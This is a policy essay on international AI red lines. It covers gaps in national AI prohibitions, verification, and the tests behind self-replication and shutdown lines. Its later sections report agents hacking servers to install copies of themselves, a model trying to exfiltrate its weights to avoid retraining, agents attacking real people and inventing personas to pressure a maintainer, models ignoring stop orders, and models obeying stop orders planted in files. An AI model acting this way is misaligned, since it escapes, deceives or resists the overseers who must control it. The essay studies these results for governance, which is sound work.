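The study also has close ties to the campaign. One of its five authors, Caio Machado, is at The Future Society, and the Call's two lead organizers helped with feedback or checking. Its finding that national law is sparse helps the campaign's case for an international treaty. These ties are no reason to reject the count, but the study is a working paper, and its authors release the records for individual provisions only on request.

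They found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of its cause. They decided against sorting the prohibitions into uses and behaviors because almost all would have counted as uses, since legislatures mostly regulate what people and companies do. The campaign's own behavior lines have the same problem.

| Target of the ban | Number | In binding law | Names a way to detect a breach |
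|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 | about half | about half |
| Capability | 24 | about a fifth | about two-fifths |

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. More than half of the rest rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. Only 14 percent of the rest, about eight prohibitions, specify an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or an election official in Singapore.

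Absolute bans are the least likely to name a detection mechanism, and 27 of the 39 name none. Many of these are in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, or in ethics charters, which rely on an organization's concern for its reputation. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have a supervisor. This gap matters for the Call because a red line is by definition an absolute ban.

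National law is weakest where the potential harm is greatest. The sample contains one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. None of the prohibitions takes effect at a set capability threshold. Existing law is strongest on surveillance. The campaign includes surveillance in its list of examples, but not among the six risk domains that it says emerged from all its workshops.

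### Do use bans have to wait for harm?

Schwab and colleagues infer from these numbers that "enforcement waits on harm". They argue that an authority can test a capability before release but can act on a use only after misconduct or damage. This is again the contrast between ex ante and ex post rules, and their inference is too strong.

A breach often comes well before any harm. A government that gives an AI launch authority breaks the rule as soon as it does so, perhaps years before a false alarm. A company breaks the EU's rule on facial images when it scrapes them, whether or not anyone later uses the database to track a protester. Rules on use can also require advance checks, as procurement conditions and licenses do. But a use ban can't be enforced until somebody notices a breach, so the 56 percent figure is more worrying than the ratio of uses to capabilities.

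The capability bans in the sample are less often binding than the use bans and less likely to name a way of detecting a breach. A ban on a capability makes testing before release possible, but someone still has to require the test. The study records only what the texts require, so it cannot show whether regulators wait for harm in practice.

The inference is most convincing for irreversible disasters. Punishing a government for delegating its launch authority would be pointless after a nuclear exchange, so if nobody can detect the delegation beforehand, the ban depends on each state's restraint.

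### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how slowly a breach can come to light when a treaty has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to be more willing to agree on rules they can verify, which is plausible, but the superpowers accepted this treaty without inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Outsiders learned how large the program was mainly from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989. Governments later tried to add a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

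The convention still did some good. It gave other governments a legal basis for accusing Moscow, and no state now openly claims a right to biological weapons. It's hard to know how many programs it prevented. But it gave honest members no reliable way to learn that another member was cheating. The United States could accept this partly because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and still had nuclear ones.

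By that standard, an unverified ban on AI launch authority is worth having, and may be a better agreement than the biological weapons ban was. A state that keeps humans in charge of launches protects itself from its own software's mistakes, whether or not its rival does the same. The danger comes when a government fears a surprise attack so fast that only a machine could respond in time. It could then automate its own response because of a rumor that its rival had done so. Declarations, published procedures and observed exercises would not disprove the rumor, but the procedures and exercises would give the government some reason to wait.

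## How could anyone show that an AI system will not cross a behavior red line?

Unlike most use bans, a behavior red line requires evidence before release of what a system will do afterwards. The campaign's red line on self-replication prohibits systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is one of the easier lines to define, but a tester would still have to decide what most of those words mean.

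### What would count as crossing the line

A working AI agent consists of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a harness (the software that lets it run commands) and a set of instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats a copy as complete when all three are on another machine and the new model answers requests. This is a good definition because anyone can check whether it is met, but the experiments produced some awkward cases. A few agents downloaded the same model from a public website instead of copying their own files. The Claude and GPT models, whose weights stay on company servers, installed Qwen, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. The result was a working agent, but not a copy of the system that installed it. A rule against uncontrolled spread should cover this case too. The IDAIS statement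 covers it more clearly than the campaign's red line does, because the statement includes creating new systems of similar ability.

Authorization is harder to establish. The researchers told the agents to replicate, so a human had authorized at least the first copy. Even a perfect success rate would therefore not show a breach. In one experiment, a single instruction led to a chain of three copies, each installing the next, and it is debatable whether anyone had authorized the third. A rule requiring a named person to approve every copy would remove the doubt, and a regulator could audit the approvals.

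Defining "capable of" requires a success rate, a level of difficulty and a limit on how much help the tester gives. A system that succeeds in 6 percent of attempts may seem incapable, but over 50 independent attempts it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What the replication tests found

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI agents had already crossed the red line on self-replication. The agents, described in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), were built on models from Meta and Alibaba that were weaker than the best of the time. The team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), pointed out that earlier evaluations had tested only the separate skills involved, whereas the team's own tested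 the whole task. According to Air and colleagues, one model in the follow-up succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. These results were less alarming than the titles suggest, because copying files to a computer one already controls is ordinary system administration.

Air and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Palisade Research, removed that advantage in May 2026. Each agent received the address of a server with one deliberate weakness and had to break in before it could install a working copy. The success rate in the table excludes refusals.

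| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (downloadable) | 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | 59 | 11 | 33% |

The smallest of these models, Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-center graphics chip to run, also produced the chain of three copies. The chain spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

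The servers were easy targets because they had no firewalls or intrusion detection and stored login details where real websites rarely do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which they did not test. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so current success rates are probably higher.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a more cautious review from October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their weakest grade, because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. But their review covers models only up to mid-2025, before most of the rise in the table. They also found that no study closely matched real-world conditions. They doubt that researchers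 could responsibly run one that did, since it would mean releasing an agent to see whether it spreads.

### Would a system do it unasked?

All of those tests measure ability, and there is much less evidence on whether systems would copy themselves without instructions. Air and colleagues report that the success rate on replication tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI recorded no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers provoked attempts by training Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group.

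In July 2026, AISI observed AI agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 such actions across 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

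AISI describes no self-replication, and no agent tried to break out of its isolated test system. The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI is also unsure how far the agent knew its targets were real. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use, but it does undermine the assumption that a capable agent will stay within its task unless told to do otherwise.

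### Testing whether a system will stop

The termination principle needs a different test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work and observed what a model did next. It used seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings of the order and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator.

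Models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The worst result for a single model was Qwen 3.8 27B's 11.7 percent, on a benchmark of command-line work. Some models confirmed that the stop order was genuine but carried on, citing unfinished work. Without the signature check, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the command-line benchmark rose from 0 to 23 percent. But a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake stop orders in files and data that the agents read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, whereas Fable 5 obeyed one.

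These figures measure whether a model stops when told to, not people's ability to stop it, which is the campaign's concern. An operator who knows where a program is running can usually end it without the model's cooperation. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face stopped July's attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own test. Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance texts on AI and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. A more relevant test of the termination principle would be a drill in which a developer had to find and stop every running copy of a model within a set time.

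### How many clean tests are enough?

The OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would require a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated purpose and setting. The article concludes that developers of language models probably cannot provide one. One reason is that they can't trace why a model produces a given output, so they can't calculate how likely a bad output is. The other is that models learn by imitating people, who protect themselves and sometimes deceive, so a better understanding of a model might only confirm that it would cross the line. The second reason is more speculative, at least for self-replication, since AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously by 2025.

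Without a theory of how the model works, a developer has to rely on trials. Suppose a system crosses the line with an unknown probability *p* each time. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

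Three million trials would be feasible but would cost a few million dollars, because a replication in the Palisade experiments took at least half an hour and the chip for a small model rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Larger models would cost more to test. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a system that handled 100 million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. In the shutdown tests based on real developers' conversations, four of the seven models had no recorded failures in 3,000 tests each, but those tests came from only 50 conversations. Treating the tests as independent would put these models' failure rates below 1 in 1,000. If a model behaves the same way throughout a conversation, however, there were effectively only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6 percent. AISI's runs were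 not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

More trials would not rule out failures that people search for on purpose. The 3/*n* bound applies only if the test inputs resemble the inputs that the system will receive in use, and an attacker looks for unusual ones. A failure that occurs once in a billion random prompts can occur every time after someone finds and shares a prompt that triggers it. Even without such a search, refusals in the Palisade experiments were unstable. The larger Qwen model refused 62 percent of the time at the first server, never at the second and 78 percent at the third.

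Systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so clean results from a system that knows it is being tested are very weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, however many there are. Biyani and colleagues reduced this problem by using real conversations, which outside judges found harder to recognize as tests than benchmark tasks. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), declines to give guarantees about a technology that may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A system could also mistake a real situation for a test. AISI's agent may have attacked real people because it thought they were part of an exercise.

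### Rules that need less proof

Weaker evidence can support a less demanding rule. A developer can measure what a system is able to do and commit in advance to safeguards, or to a halt, once it passes a threshold, without having to prove that the system will never do something. As long as a model is too weak to replicate itself even with expert help, that weakness is a decent safety case.

Once a model is capable enough to cross the line, the developer needs other arguments. Anthropic lists monitoring, restrictions on what models can access inside the company, and evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. For self-replication, the developer of a closed model could add that its security keeps the weights from leaving the data center. Together these barriers might make an uncontrolled copy very unlikely, though nobody could reliably estimate the probability. Developers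 of downloadable models can't make the security argument, because they have already released the weights.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites AI companies' safety frameworks as a sign that behavior lines are already coming into operation, but Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened their frameworks on self-replication. Anthropic's policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version downgraded it to a checkpoint, and the February 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication from the capabilities it tracks to its "research categories", where it no longer holds up a release. The Decoder describes these categories as risks that the company does not yet understand or measure well enough.

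Both companies keep a threshold for AI that improves AI. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it is still the basis of its approach. Anthropic has replaced the threshold that CeSIA's agenda quoted, and its latest version took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | a superhuman AI research scientist | models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost |
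| Speed | a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | twice the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much, with automation a plausible cause |
| Consequence | halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | a "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the whole industry |

Anthropic's threshold would trigger sooner, but OpenAI's has the firmer consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company now says it cannot unilaterally follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry, because if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. This reasoning weakens Anthropic's policy as a red line, but it is a good argument for an international red line.

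The online post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's threshold was triggered. It also says that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which GPT-5.5 had no external evaluators. The post proposes a halt when an independent body finds that models have a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be much easier to check, though success at long tasks is only a proxy for the ability to speed up AI research.

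A threshold can also put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, for a model more recent than GPT-5.6-Sol, without waiting for proof that the model had them.

### What AI researchers think of such lines

People who build these systems disagree about whether thresholds for self-improvement would work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, many of them from leading companies, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split on red lines.

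A forecasting researcher among the participants said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. This objection could be raised against the two-month threshold. A scientist at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and another participant said that a red line could hold back useful work if set too early or be useless if set too late. Almost all participants favored transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting.

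The split bears only indirectly on the campaign, because the interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a ban, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. Reporting and red lines are also not entirely separate options, because nobody can enforce a threshold without knowing how capable the models are.

### What one state could check about another

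Anthropic's worry about less careful competitors also applies to governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check on each other: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could eventually show which models, data and code a large data center has run, and whether a state is hiding other centers. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soon, but much of the hardware still needs years of development.

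Power use and chip counts can indicate that a large model is running, but not whether it would copy itself if it had the chance. To find out, an inspector would have to test the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspector could then confirm that the tested model is the one in service, without being able to steal it. But the test would be no better than the ones developers use now, and Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify. Baker and colleagues distinguish between verifying that a model meets a technical rule and knowing that the rule prevents the harm.

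Monitoring is more useful against replication than against most other behaviors, because a model has to move its weights to copy itself. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep weights inside a data center, and close monitoring of everything the model does there. This could work for the largest closed models, but it would miss the ones Palisade used. The six methods are designed for operations that run thousands of chips for months, while Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip.

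### Who would run the tests?

The campaign's proposed international inspection body would also write standard audit procedures, and the campaign suggests that the existing network of national AI safety and security institutes could help. The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is, because nuclear inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether an argument about future behavior is good enough.

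National institutes have the expertise but usually lack the power. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied can act on their own findings, and that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. AISI's incident also shows that testing can be dangerous, so an international body would need better containment than AISI, one of the most experienced institutes, had in July.

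Models that companies keep for their own use are the hardest to check. The campaign's red line on self-replication covers development as well as deployment, but a check before release misses models that are never released. Field and colleagues report that 17 of their 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep to themselves more of the models that are best at coding and research. OpenAI's July incident began in an internal test, so such models can do harm outside the company without being released.

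Chip monitoring could reveal that a company is running a large undeclared model, and whistleblowers could report what it does. Evaluators who work inside the company would see more, including how the model behaves in daily work, which it is less likely to mistake for a test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to Perez. But the endorsements give evaluators no legal right of access, and no American law specifies who could order a company to stop if the evaluators found that a model had crossed a line.
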